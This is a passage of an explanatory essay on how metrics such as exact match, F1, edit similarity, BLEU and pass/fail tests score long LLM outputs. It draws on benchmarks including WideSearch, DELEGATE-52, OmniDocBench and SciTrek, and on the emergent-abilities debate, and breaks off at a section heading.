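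Later systems score higher on cells and rows. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an item F1 of 80.3% and a row F1 of 56.5% for a system of cooperating agents built on the model GLM-5. These figures aren't comparable with the table above because they take the best of three runs for each task, which raises them. Claude Sonnet 4 with several agents had reached 73.1% and 52.2% in 2025, taking the best of four runs. The main results for SearchOS on WideSearch don't include a success rate, so it's unclear how many more tables a user could accept unchecked.

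In the single-agent results, o3 has almost twice Claude Sonnet 4's success rate but trails it by 5.3 points on item F1. o3 also leads on row F1, so its correct cells must fall in the same rows more often, and more tables have no errors when errors are clustered. Success rate and item F1 also give opposite rankings of the two models with several agents, although Claude Sonnet 4 then leads slightly on row F1.

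The gap in success rate is based on few tables, whereas the gap in item F1 is based on many thousands of cells. o3 succeeded in about 36 of 800 attempts, across 18 different tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in about 18, across ten. This is weak evidence that o3 would also lead on a new set of tasks.

Ko-WideSearch has 228 tables on Korean subjects such as elections, sports seasons and television series. GPT-5.5 had an item F1 of 92.8%, a column F1 of 74.3%, a row F1 of 53.7% and a success rate of 19.3%. It nearly always found the right keys but often filled in other cells incorrectly. The item F1 can't be compared with the 57.3% in WideSearch, because Ko-WideSearch counts keys and WideSearch counts cells. Row F1 and success rate are defined the same way in both, but Ko-WideSearch tables are much smaller, with an average of 64 cells besides the keys.

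The ranking of two weaker systems on Ko-WideSearch also depends on the metric. Solar-Open-2-preview, from Jeong's employer Upstage, got 9.7% of the tables entirely right, against 5.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, but its row F1 was 24.4% against 33.3%. Jeong attributes this to Solar getting a few short, easy tables perfect and doing badly on the rest. Parsing failures could also explain it, because Solar returned a readable table only 62.7% of the time, often writing its findings as prose instead, while GPT-5.4-mini did so 98.2% of the time. If all unreadable answers scored zero, Solar's row F1 on the readable ones was about 39%, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4-mini. Solar would then lead on both metrics on readable tables, and the reversal would come from scoring failed parses as zero.

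## Do similarity scores notice the errors that matter?

A similarity metric is a good measure of quality if damaging errors lower it more than harmless differences do. On the invoice register, the common metrics often fail this test, but the register is an invented example. Testing them on real documents requires a second score that measures damage more directly, such as one from a program that interprets the document's format.

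### Edits that should cancel out

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote such programs for 52 kinds of document. Their Microsoft Research benchmark, DELEGATE-52, tests whether people can hand editing work to a model without checking the result. It has 310 work environments in fields such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model doesn't need.

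Every task in the benchmark comes with a second instruction that reverses it. For example, the model splits the ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so the benchmark needs no reference for the files in between. Laban and colleagues ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, with each trip starting from the previous one's result.

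A program for each domain then splits the final document and the original into their parts and computes a weighted similarity between 0 and 1. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g can lower the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients has no effect. As a check, the researchers deleted blocks from each type of document and confirmed that the score fell by at least the share removed.

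All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best lost 25% of the content on average, and the average across all models was about 50%. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a drop of 10+ points in one round trip | Share of all losses from such drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
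| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 | 97% | 97% |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can miss large differences. The type of document also matters. Seventeen of the 19 models lost almost nothing on Python code but did worse on recipes and fiction.

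Final scores were lower for longer documents. In a separate test with documents from five domains, GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. It also scored lower when the edits varied (66.9) than when it did and undid the same edit ten times (87.1). Giving four GPT models basic tools for handling files and running code lowered their final scores by about six points on average, though Laban and colleagues note that better tools might change this.

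The method only covers edits that can be undone and documents that a program can parse, which excludes requests like "improve the style". It also doesn't separate errors made in the edit from errors made in its reversal. A model that does only half of an edit has less to reverse, and a model judge found such half-done edits in about one step in six, so the scores may be somewhat too high. Real users would review some results and ask for corrections, which the simulation doesn't allow. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 within 16 months, so newer models probably lose less.

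### Large losses behind a smooth average

Most round trips leave the document almost intact, but a few lower its score by 10 to 30 points or more. The average scores fall by a few points per round trip, which makes the loss look gradual. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total loss to drops of at least ten points, but their results for individual models range from 81% to 97%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs lost an average of 22.2 points, not counting later recoveries, and 19.2 of those points came from large drops. Since 38% of the runs had a large drop, those runs must have lost about 50 points each, on average, from large drops. The remaining runs lost at most about five points on average. Most documents therefore come back nearly intact and a minority lose about half their score, although the average score of 81 might suggest that every document comes back about a fifth worse.

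Some of the large drops may come from a small mistake that made a file hard to parse. The researchers looked for such cases and made the parsers more tolerant, but they say the parsers probably still have some gaps.

The kind of damage also changes as models improve. In the 38 domains where counting elements such as ledger entries makes sense, missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the damage by the Claude models was content that was still there but wrong. Almost any similarity metric detects missing content because it makes the document shorter, but wrong content of about the same length is harder to detect.

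### Eight generic measures compared with the parsers

Laban and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose measures could have replaced their 52 programs. They scored 9,851 results, spread evenly over domains and levels of damage, with eight generic measures and computed each measure's Spearman rank correlation with the parser-based score. This correlation is 1 if two scores put the documents in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Because a document cut in half is easy to give a low score, they repeated the comparison for the roughly 4,600 results whose length was within 20% of the original's.

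| Measure | Correlation, all results | Correlation, similar length | Variance explained, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 0.634 | 0.474 | 22% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.624 | 0.433 | 19% |
| Embeddings, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.602 | 0.405 | 16% |
| Embeddings, OpenAI small | 0.567 | 0.384 | 15% |
| Embeddings, OpenAI large | 0.553 | 0.340 | 12% |
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.530 | 0.393 | 15% |
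| GPT-5 Nano as a judge | 0.526 | 0.368 | 14% |
| BERTScore | 0.413 | 0.284 | 8% |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so a program can compare two texts by comparing their numbers. BERTScore compares embeddings of individual tokens. It came last, probably because it processes only the first 512 tokens and most of the documents are several times longer.

The last column is the square of the correlation, and it applies to the order of the documents, not to their scores. The paper's summary says that generic measures explain at most 25% of the variance, but this is true only for outputs of similar length. Across all outputs, the best measure explains about 40%. Still, users most need help with the outputs of similar length, because they can't detect the damage from the document's size.

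ROUGE-L and the Levenshtein ratio often gave scores that were too low, because they penalised harmless changes in wording or layout. Embeddings and model judges often gave scores that were too high, because a document with serious errors can still look much like the original. ROUGE-L is free to run and did almost as well as GPT-5.4, which cost nearly $5 per 1,000 judgments.

These correlations probably understate how well the measures rank versions of a single document. They pool 52 formats, and an edit similarity of 0.95 might mean one wrong date in a calendar but a completely different pattern in a textile file. A measure could therefore rank the versions of one ledger well and still have a low pooled correlation. The parser-based score also depends on choices such as the 40% weight for ingredients, which may explain some of the disagreement.

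The figure for edit similarity is also approximate because it comes from Python's SequenceMatcher, which looks for long matching blocks rather than the smallest number of edits. The researchers did not test BLEU.

### Two thresholds that accept different texts

Evaluators often turn a similarity score into a decision by setting a threshold. Researchers who study memorisation have to do this, because a model can reproduce a passage from its training data with a few changes, and they must decide how many changes it can have and still count as a copy.

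In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) compared two thresholds for counting a continuation as close to the text of *Winnie the Pooh*: an edit distance of at most five tokens and a BLEU score of at least 0.75. They gave Llama 2 models 50 tokens from the book, searched for the most likely 50-token continuations, and added up the probabilities of the close ones. They counted a passage as extractable if the total was at least 0.1%.

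For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, 895 passages met the edit-distance criterion and 1,012 met the BLEU criterion. Of these, 889 met both, 123 met only the BLEU criterion, and six met only the edit-distance criterion. Cooper and colleagues read the texts that met only one criterion and found that all of them were very close to the original, so using either criterion alone would have missed real copies.

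The 123 passages that only BLEU accepted differed mainly in formatting, such as line breaks, punctuation style or plain characters in place of special ones, and sometimes slightly in word order. A line break or an unusual quotation mark is a separate token for a language model, so such changes can amount to between six and 15 edits while leaving nearly all the words intact. BLEU compares words, so these changes barely affect its score.

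The six passages that only edit distance accepted had a few changes to individual words, such as different capitalization in the book's made-up words or one verb in place of another. Each changed word can break as many as four 4-grams. In a 40-word passage, four changed words spaced well apart lower BLEU to about 0.73, just under the threshold, but count as only four edits if each word is one token.

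*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) chose the BLEU threshold of 0.75 by reading examples, and set it high on purpose. Every text above it was clearly memorised, and so were some below it. The paper used BLEU rather than edit distance because language researchers find BLEU easier to interpret. The threshold gives a sensible, cautious lower bound on memorisation for 50-token passages, but that doesn't justify using 0.75 for anything else.

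Both thresholds would work differently on a long output. A BLEU threshold of 0.75 would accept the 500-word invoice register with 48 of its 100 amounts wrong. A limit of five word edits would accept a register with five wrong payments but reject output E, which has 100 harmless commas. As outputs grow, a threshold on a proportion allows more errors in total, while a fixed limit on edits allows a smaller share of errors.

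### Edit distance or pass/fail checks for transcribed pages

Developers of systems that transcribe scanned pages and PDF files have argued about the same problem, and two of their benchmarks take opposite approaches. OmniDocBench compares the whole transcription with a reference. According to *Falcon Perception* (2026), a program pairs each block of the output with a block of the reference, then computes the edit distance between paired blocks of text. A separate measure compares the structure and contents of tables. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) adds that OmniDocBench scores formulas separately and uses another edit distance for the order of the blocks.

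The main argument for edit distance is that it counts every character on the page, so the score can reflect errors that nobody thought to test for, and a partly correct page gets partial credit. It also suits tasks where every departure from the source is an error. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), a study of how faithfully models transcribe text, uses edit similarity for characters and an edit-based error rate for words.

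In olmOCR-Bench, each page instead has a few facts that a program can check. A test might require that a certain sentence appears, that a page number does not, or that a table cell is under the right header. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) gives two reasons for preferring such tests.

A page can have several correct transcriptions. A caption beside the main text can come before or after it, but edit distance heavily penalises whichever position the reference doesn't use. It can also give partial credit when the caption interrupts the main text, which is much worse. A test that checks whether two passages of the main text follow each other without the caption in between accepts both correct versions and rejects the interrupted one.

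The other reason is that similar text doesn't always produce the same result. In one example, a model's code for a mathematical formula looked quite different from the reference but displayed the same formula. A second model's code was closer to the reference but displayed a wrong formula. Edit distance ranks the second model higher, while a test of the displayed formula passes only the first.

Both objections apply less to OmniDocBench than to a single edit distance over the whole page, because OmniDocBench pairs blocks before comparing them and scores their order separately. Poznanski and colleagues acknowledge that it has also improved how it handles formulas. However, *Falcon Perception* notes that the scores are sensitive to how well the pairing works.

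Pass/fail tests, by contrast, leave most of the page unchecked. According to the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), olmOCR-Bench has 7,010 tests for 1,403 pages, or about five per page. If none of a page's tests covers a wrong amount, the error doesn't affect the score. People also had to check every test by hand. Poznanski and colleagues later had a model rebuild pages as web pages and generated 30,381 tests from 2,186 of them, for about $0.12 per page. But they used these tests to train their own system, not to extend the benchmark.

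The two approaches can complement each other, and developers often report both, as *Infinity Parser* (2025) does.

### Changing one thing at a time

Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of score in a later benchmark, *ParseBench-2*, by altering correct transcriptions. They changed one thing at a time, such as a digit, a heading or the position of a paragraph, and recorded how far each score fell. They had decided beforehand how much each kind of change should lower a score. For example, a wrong amount should lower it by at least ten points out of 100, and a harmless change of format should not lower it at all.

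Edit similarity sometimes penalized misplaced text more than missing text, although a reader would usually prefer misplaced text. On one page, moving a sidebar lowered the score to 63.8, while deleting it lowered the score only to 81.9. Output C in the invoice register lost points for the same reason.

Pass/fail tests can also miss how serious an error is, because a pass rate counts every test equally. On a page from a company's annual report, a misspelled word and a wrong share of revenue each lowered the pass rate from an earlier version of the benchmark by half a point. On another page, a system that invented an entire table of percentages scored 98.6, the same as a system that transcribed the page correctly.

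Scores for tables were no better. One score, the average of two table-matching measures, was 98.7 for a 459-cell table with ten wrong numbers. It was only 13.2 for a table whose rows and columns were swapped, although every value still had the right labels.

Doulcet and colleagues rated each score with a number that is 100 if the score always reacts as they wanted and can be negative if it often doesn't. For plain text, OmniDocBench's edit similarity got 29.5 and the earlier pass rate got 25.3. Their new metric got 88.5, but they had tuned it on the same test cases. They also work for LlamaIndex, which sells the benchmark's top-ranked system, and the penalties reflect their own judgment. The sidebar and invented-table examples don't depend on any of this, since anyone can see which output is worse.

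Using a language model as the judge didn't solve the problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 usually preferred a correct page to a damaged one, but when both pages had errors, it chose the one with the more serious error in 29% of comparisons. The test was small, with one page per type of error and a single prompt, but the result is consistent with the modest correlation that Laban and colleagues found for GPT-5.4.

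### Uses for a similarity score

A similarity score can't show that a long output is safe to use. In the invoice register, the output with one wrong payment has a higher edit similarity than either of the two correct outputs, one with commas and the other with swapped halves. Unless the evaluator normalises and sorts the records first, any threshold low enough to accept both correct outputs also accepts the one with the wrong payment, and even the one where every amount is wrong.

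Similarity scores are more useful for finding regressions, which are outputs that got worse after someone changed the model, the prompt or the software. The documents and their format stay the same, so the evaluator doesn't have to compare scores across formats. A sudden fall in score shows where to look. Because large failures can be rare, the lowest scores are more informative than the average. If one document in 100 falls from 1 to 0.5, the average drops by only 0.005. An unchanged score doesn't rule out new errors, particularly if they affect only a few characters.

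Similarity scores can also find near misses among the outputs that fail an exact match. In the test with *Winnie the Pooh*, 624 passages were extractable word for word, and the two thresholds together found 394 more. For a table, the outputs with the highest similarity are worth comparing side by side with the reference. This quickly shows whether the remaining difference is a comma or a wrong amount, which the score can't show.

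Evaluators can easily test whether a metric detects the errors they care about. Following the method of Doulcet and colleagues, they can put one such error into a copy of a correct output, make a harmless change to another copy, and compare the two scores. If the harmless change lowers the score more, the metric is unsuitable for accepting or rejecting outputs.

Much of an edited document often doesn't need a similarity score. If someone asks for changes to a dozen clauses of a contract, every other clause should stay exactly as it was. A program can check each of the other clauses for an exact match and leave only the dozen changed clauses for a person or a more detailed test.

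## Does the choice of metric change which model or output looks best?

Two metrics can rank the same outputs in opposite orders, even if an evaluator knew exactly how likely each possible answer was to be correct. Machine learning researchers explained why for multi-label classification, in which a program assigns several yes/no labels to one input, such as labels for the topics a news story covers. Their results also apply to a batch of labels from a language model.

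### The most probable output and the best guess for each item

Suppose a model has to answer four yes/no questions about an unclear document, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The right answers are 0000 with probability 0.3, and 0111, 1011, 1101 or 1110 with probability 0.175 each. No other combination is possible.

The most probable combination (the joint mode) is 0000, so it has the best chance of an exact match. But each question's correct answer is yes with probability 3 × 0.175 = 0.525, so choosing the most likely answer to each question gives 1111. This output gets 4 × 0.525 = 2.1 answers right on average, more than any other. It can never be an exact match, though, because every possible combination contains at least one no.

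| Output | Chance of an exact match | Expected right answers out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 30% | 1.9 |
| 0111, 1011, 1101 or 1110 | 17.5% | 2.05 |
| 1111 | 0% | 2.1 |

Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues analysed this conflict in general in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (2012), using two measures of error. Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, and subset 0/1 loss is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) notes that these are the opposites of an item-level score and exact match, respectively.

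To minimise expected Hamming loss, a program needs only the probability of each label on its own. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) gives the rule, which is to predict a label whenever its probability is above one half, whether or not the labels depend on each other. To minimise subset 0/1 loss, the program generally also needs to know which labels tend to occur together.

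Dembczyński and colleagues proved that both approaches give the same output if the labels are independent given the input. The probability of a combination is then the product of its labels' probabilities, so choosing the most probable value for each label also gives the most probable combination. The approaches also agree if one combination has a probability of at least 0.5, since each label in it must then be at least that likely. This condition usually holds for a clearly legible document, so the approaches conflict mainly when a document is ambiguous in a way that affects several items together.

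Optimising for one metric can greatly lower the score on another. Choosing the likeliest value of each item can make a perfect output almost 50 percentage points less likely than choosing the joint mode, the most likely complete output. With more than three items, the joint mode's expected share of correct items can in turn fall short of the best possible share by almost (m − 2)/(m + 2), where m is the number of items. This limit rises from 33 percentage points for four items to 96 for 100.

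For example, suppose a file lists 100 payments without their currency. There is a 10% chance that all of them are in euros. Otherwise, one is in euros and the rest are in dollars, and each payment is equally likely to be the one in euros. Labelling every payment as euros is the joint mode, because each other possible combination has a probability of 0.9%. This gets about 11 labels right on average. Labelling every payment as dollars gets about 89 right on average, but never gets all 100 right.

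The best output for F1 can differ from the best output for exact match and accuracy, even when the items are independent. If each of 100 posts has a 40% chance of being harmful, answering "no" every time is best for both exact match and accuracy. This gives an accuracy of about 60%, but an F1 of 0 for the harmful label. Answering "yes" every time lowers accuracy to about 40% and raises F1 to about 57%. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) proves more generally that the best output for exact match can have an F1 far below the best possible.

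### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and a procedure called decoding uses these probabilities to produce one output. Some decoding methods look for the most probable output as a whole. Minimum Bayes risk decoding looks for the output with the lowest expected loss under a chosen metric. Dembczyński and colleagues give the same rule for classifiers. If L(Y, y) is the loss from returning y when the correct output is Y, the best output for an input x is

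h*(x) = the y that minimises E[L(Y, y) | x].

Since a program can't check every possible output, it samples perhaps 1,000 outputs from the model, scores each against all the samples as stand-in references, and picks the one with the best average score. In the four-question example, if the model's probabilities are accurate, about 300 samples are 0000 and about 175 are each of the other combinations it writes. With exact match as the metric, the program picks 0000, the most common sample. With item accuracy, it picks one of the other combinations, such as 0111. It can't pick 1111 because the model never writes it, but a program that took a majority vote on each question would produce 1111.

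Voting on each item is practical for a long list of labels if the program can align the samples. Finding the most probable whole output is harder because every sample of a 500-row table may be different.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next token at each step, doesn't reliably find either optimum. In the example, it writes 1 (probability 0.525), then another 1 (probability 2/3), after which 0 and 1 are equally likely. It ends with 1101 or 1110, neither of which is the most probable output or the one with the most right answers on average.

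All of these methods depend on the model's probabilities. If a model misreads a column the same way in most of its samples, neither a vote nor a search for the most probable output will correct the error.

Two teams could use the same model with different decoding methods and each score best on a different metric. Dembczyński and colleagues criticise papers that test a new method on many metrics without stating which metric the method is meant to optimise, because readers may conclude that one method can be best on all of them.

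### The dispute over sudden abilities

The choice of metric also became central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed close to zero and then rose sharply, at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models.

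Wei and colleagues recognised that exact match might hide gradual progress, so they examined six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters scored no better than chance. The models' cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, improved with size even among these small models. So the models were making progress that exact match, BLEU and accuracy did not show.

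Wei and colleagues also plotted performance on three text-generation tasks under every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate how similar two texts are. The jump appeared under every metric. They concluded that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, especially as jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where only one answer is correct.

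Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metrics caused most of the sudden jumps in scores as models grow. Suppose the probability p of getting a token right rises steadily with model size. For an answer of L tokens, exact match is about p^L, while the expected number of token edits is about L(1 − p). With five tokens, raising p from 20% to 40% removes one error on average, as does raising it from 80% to 100%, but exact match rises from 0.03% to 1% in the first case and from 33% to 100% in the second.

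Schaeffer and colleagues compared exact match with token edit distance on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact match rose abruptly with model size, but token edit distance, computed from the same answers, improved smoothly. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models had an exact match rate above chance.

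Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the jumps that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also produced jumps on purpose. Image classifiers that improved gradually seemed to gain an ability suddenly when a test gave credit only for sets of images that were all classified correctly.

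Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues also weaken the evidence from BLEU and ROUGE, because both metrics can change sharply with the error rate. If each word of a long text is right with probability p, independently of the others, BLEU is roughly p^2.5, so it also rises faster as p approaches 1. The researchers attribute ROUGE's sharp changes to how one version combines matches from several references. But with a single reference, ROUGE should rise roughly in line with the share of correct words, so a jump is harder to attribute to the metric.

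Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that sudden abilities are impossible. They also could not query several of the models with reported jumps. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the group's work had not fully dispelled the idea of sudden abilities.

Wu and Lo (2024) proposed a different explanation in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and grouped the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups improved together. On two of the three tasks they examined most closely, a sharp rise remained even under a version of the Brier score.

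Part of this pattern could come from the method. Wu and Lo grouped the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them, then plotted the same models' results for each group. Some questions would count as hard because medium-sized models happened to get them wrong, which would produce a dip in the curve for hard questions.

Wu and Lo also criticised token edit distance, using a task in which models unscramble the letters of a word. Edit distance improved at first and then levelled off, while exact match jumped. Models' edit distances were about the same on easy, medium and hard questions and correlated poorly with exact match, so edit distance would be a poor basis for forecasting how many words a model would get right. Wu and Lo's own alternative to edit distance separated the difficulty groups well but also predicted exact match poorly. This was a preliminary analysis of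 one task with very short answers, and Wei and colleagues had left that task out of their comparison of metrics because they considered exact match the only sensible metric for it. Unlike a nearly unscrambled word, which is simply wrong, a table with 99 of 100 correct rows may still be useful.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in performance but not all. One kind that remains appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, and the results can fall into two separate clusters that an average over the runs would hide. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that the debate about metrics misses the point, because the abilities arise from the complex dynamics of large nonlinear networks. This philosophical argument doesn't help to choose between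 exact match and an item-level score.

The models in the original dispute are now several years old, but the metric's effect on the curve follows from arithmetic and applies to any model. In the calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues, the metric changes the distances between models but not their order, because a higher p improves both exact match and edit distance. The order can change only if the models differ in more than p.

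### Exact match and F1 on SciTrek

In *SciTrek*, Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models under both exact match and F1, using 2,121 questions about collections of scientific articles. One question, for example, requires listing the number of words in each title, sorted by the number of authors, with an answer such as "9, 17, 5, 6, 9, 12". The reference answers come from database queries. This table shows some of the results, in percent, for collections of about 128,000 tokens.

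| Model | Exact match | F1 | Average F1 of answers that failed exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.5 | 63.8 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 42.0 | 55.1 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 29.3 | 42.3 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0 | 48.8 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | 29.7 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5 | 15.1 | 12 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because an exact match has an F1 of 100. Li and colleagues report that the gap between the metrics is largest for lists.

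Their results rank the top two models the same way under both metrics, but the order changes further down, although they also write that the ranking is the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro is behind Qwen3-4B-Thinking on exact match but ahead of it on F1, and Llama-3.3-70B similarly overtakes the DeepSeek model. In both cases, the model that moves up has a much higher F1 on its failed answers. With 728 questions at this length, the 3.3-point gap in exact match between Gemini and Qwen3-4B-Thinking could be due to chance.

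A larger reversal appears in another part of the test, where the models received short database tables with the relevant facts instead of the articles. Larger collections have longer answers on average.

| Size of the collection | Average answer length | Exact match, Gemini 2.5 Pro / Qwen3-4B-Thinking | F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro / Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 8 words | 83.5 / 83.1 | 88.3 / 85.8 |
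| 512,000 tokens | 31 words | 55.4 / 71.8 | 79.0 / 79.4 |
| 1 million tokens | 64 words | 31.5 / 52.3 | 69.8 / 63.6 |

For the largest collections, Gemini is 21 points behind Qwen3-4B-Thinking on exact match but six points ahead on F1. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 21 points on 614 questions. Gemini seems to have made small mistakes in many long answers, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking got more of them entirely right but did worse on the rest. Li and colleagues limited Gemini to 512 tokens of reasoning, which may have contributed. The tables also get longer as the collections grow, so answer length may not be the only cause.

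### When rankings agree

Suppose two models each produce many outputs with n items. For each model,

item error rate = share of outputs with an error × average errors in those outputs / n.

Exact match depends only on the share of outputs with an error, while item error rate also depends on how many errors those outputs contain. The two metrics give the same ranking if the model that fails less often also makes no more errors, on average, when it fails. If it makes more, the ranking can reverse. For example, suppose two models each produce 100-item outputs. Model A fails on 10% of its outputs and gets 20 items wrong each time, so its item error rate is 2%. Model B fails on 50% but gets only two items wrong each time, so its rate is 1%. A scores much higher on exact match, 90% to 50%, even though B makes half as many item errors.

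If an output of n items fails exact match, between 1 and n of its items are wrong. Dembczyński and colleagues show that the item error rate therefore lies between 1/n of the failure rate and the full failure rate. With four items, a model that fails less than a quarter as often as another must also have the lower item error rate. With 100 items, we can infer this from the exact match scores alone only if the model fails less than a hundredth as often. Exact match and item error rate can therefore rank models differently across a wider range of failure rates when outputs are longer.

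Rankings can agree without such a large gap. If errors are independent and equally likely for every item, higher item accuracy always means a higher chance of a perfect output. Rankings also tend to agree when both models are so accurate that nearly every failed output contains exactly one error, because the item error rate is then close to the failure rate divided by n.

Metrics are more likely to disagree about which model is best when the models fail in different ways. A model that occasionally stops halfway through a table loses many items at once, while one that sometimes misreads a digit loses a few items in many tables. In WideSearch, o3 had more perfect tables than Claude Sonnet 4 but fewer correct cells because the two models' errors clustered differently.

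For edit similarity, BLEU and ROUGE, the models must also use the same format, or the evaluator must normalise their outputs first, so that harmless differences like the commas in output E don't affect the ranking.

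## When should one error count as total failure?

In the last example, Model A fails on 10% of its outputs and Model B on 50%, but a failed output from Model A contains 20 errors, compared with two for Model B. Which model to choose depends on how the errors affect the person who uses the output.

If people use the items separately, the losses add up. Suppose each output is a list of 100 payments, and every wrong payment costs $5 to put right. A makes two errors per output on average and B makes one, so the expected losses are $10 and $5. In general, if each error costs c, the expected loss on n items is

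c × n × (1 − item accuracy).

An item-level score therefore ranks models by their losses, and it makes no difference whether the errors are spread out or clustered.

If one error voids the whole output, the loss is V whenever there is any error, however many there are. The expected loss is

V × (1 − share of perfect outputs),

so an all-or-nothing score fits. If the bank rejects any payment file with an error in it, and the missed deadline costs $1,000, A's expected loss is $100 and B's is $500.

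Many outputs can contain both kinds of error. A critical error, such as an invalid account number, makes the bank reject the file, while a minor one, such as a misspelled name, costs only its own repair. The expected loss is then

V × (chance of at least one critical error) + c × (expected number of minor errors).

Suppose each error has a 10% chance of being critical, independently of the others. A failed output from A has 20 errors, so the chance that at least one is critical is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. For a failed output from B, which has two errors, the chance is 19%.

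| What errors cost | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 per error | $10 | $5 |
| $1,000 for any error | $100 | $500 |
| $1,000 for any critical error, $5 per minor error | $97 | $100 |

In the mixed case, the two models cost almost the same, and B is cheaper if V is below about $630. If half of the errors are critical, A is far cheaper, at $105 against $378. Neither exact match nor item accuracy shows which model is cheaper, so when errors are mixed, an evaluator should report the share of outputs with a critical error and the average number of minor errors per output. Readers can then calculate the costs with their own V and c.

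### When does one error spoil the rest?

An all-or-nothing score seems most natural when items depend on each other, when errors are hard to find or fix, or when nobody can undo what was done with the output. These conditions differ in their effects.

Dependence between items is the clearest reason for a strict score. In directions from one city to another, a wrong turn makes the later directions useless. But some dependent errors are easy to fix. In Serval's ledger test, a count that was ten too high carried over into every later line, and subtracting ten from those lines would fix them all. The dependence also has to affect how people use the items. A model's errors can cluster in a list of unrelated labels, but the correct labels are still just as useful.

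Errors cause an all-or-nothing loss when someone knows that an output is wrong but not where. Suppose the amounts on 100 invoices should add up to a known total and don't. A clerk then has to search the whole register, so the first error requires a full search and further errors add little work. Without the known total, a bad register looks the same as a good one, and the clerk has to check every register or none. Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than the losses it prevents. If a single error would void an output, those losses depend on the share of outputs that are perfect.

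Expensive repair is a reason to count one error as total failure only if the expense doesn't depend on the number of errors. If an expert needs $50 worth of time to correct one label, ten labels cost $500, and an item-level score still fits. If the only remedy is to run the model again, one error requires a rerun just as 20 do. If runs are independent and someone can recognise a perfect output, getting one takes 1/s attempts on average, where s is the share of outputs that are perfect. That is 2.7 attempts when s is 37% and about 170 when it is 0.6%.

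An error does more harm when the action can't be undone, but that doesn't change whether one error ruins the whole output. If a company sends 100 payments and can't recover the one that was wrong, it loses that payment, but the other 99 recipients still have the right amount. Irreversibility matters mainly because errors can't be fixed afterward, which makes checking beforehand more valuable.

### Code, proofs and instructions

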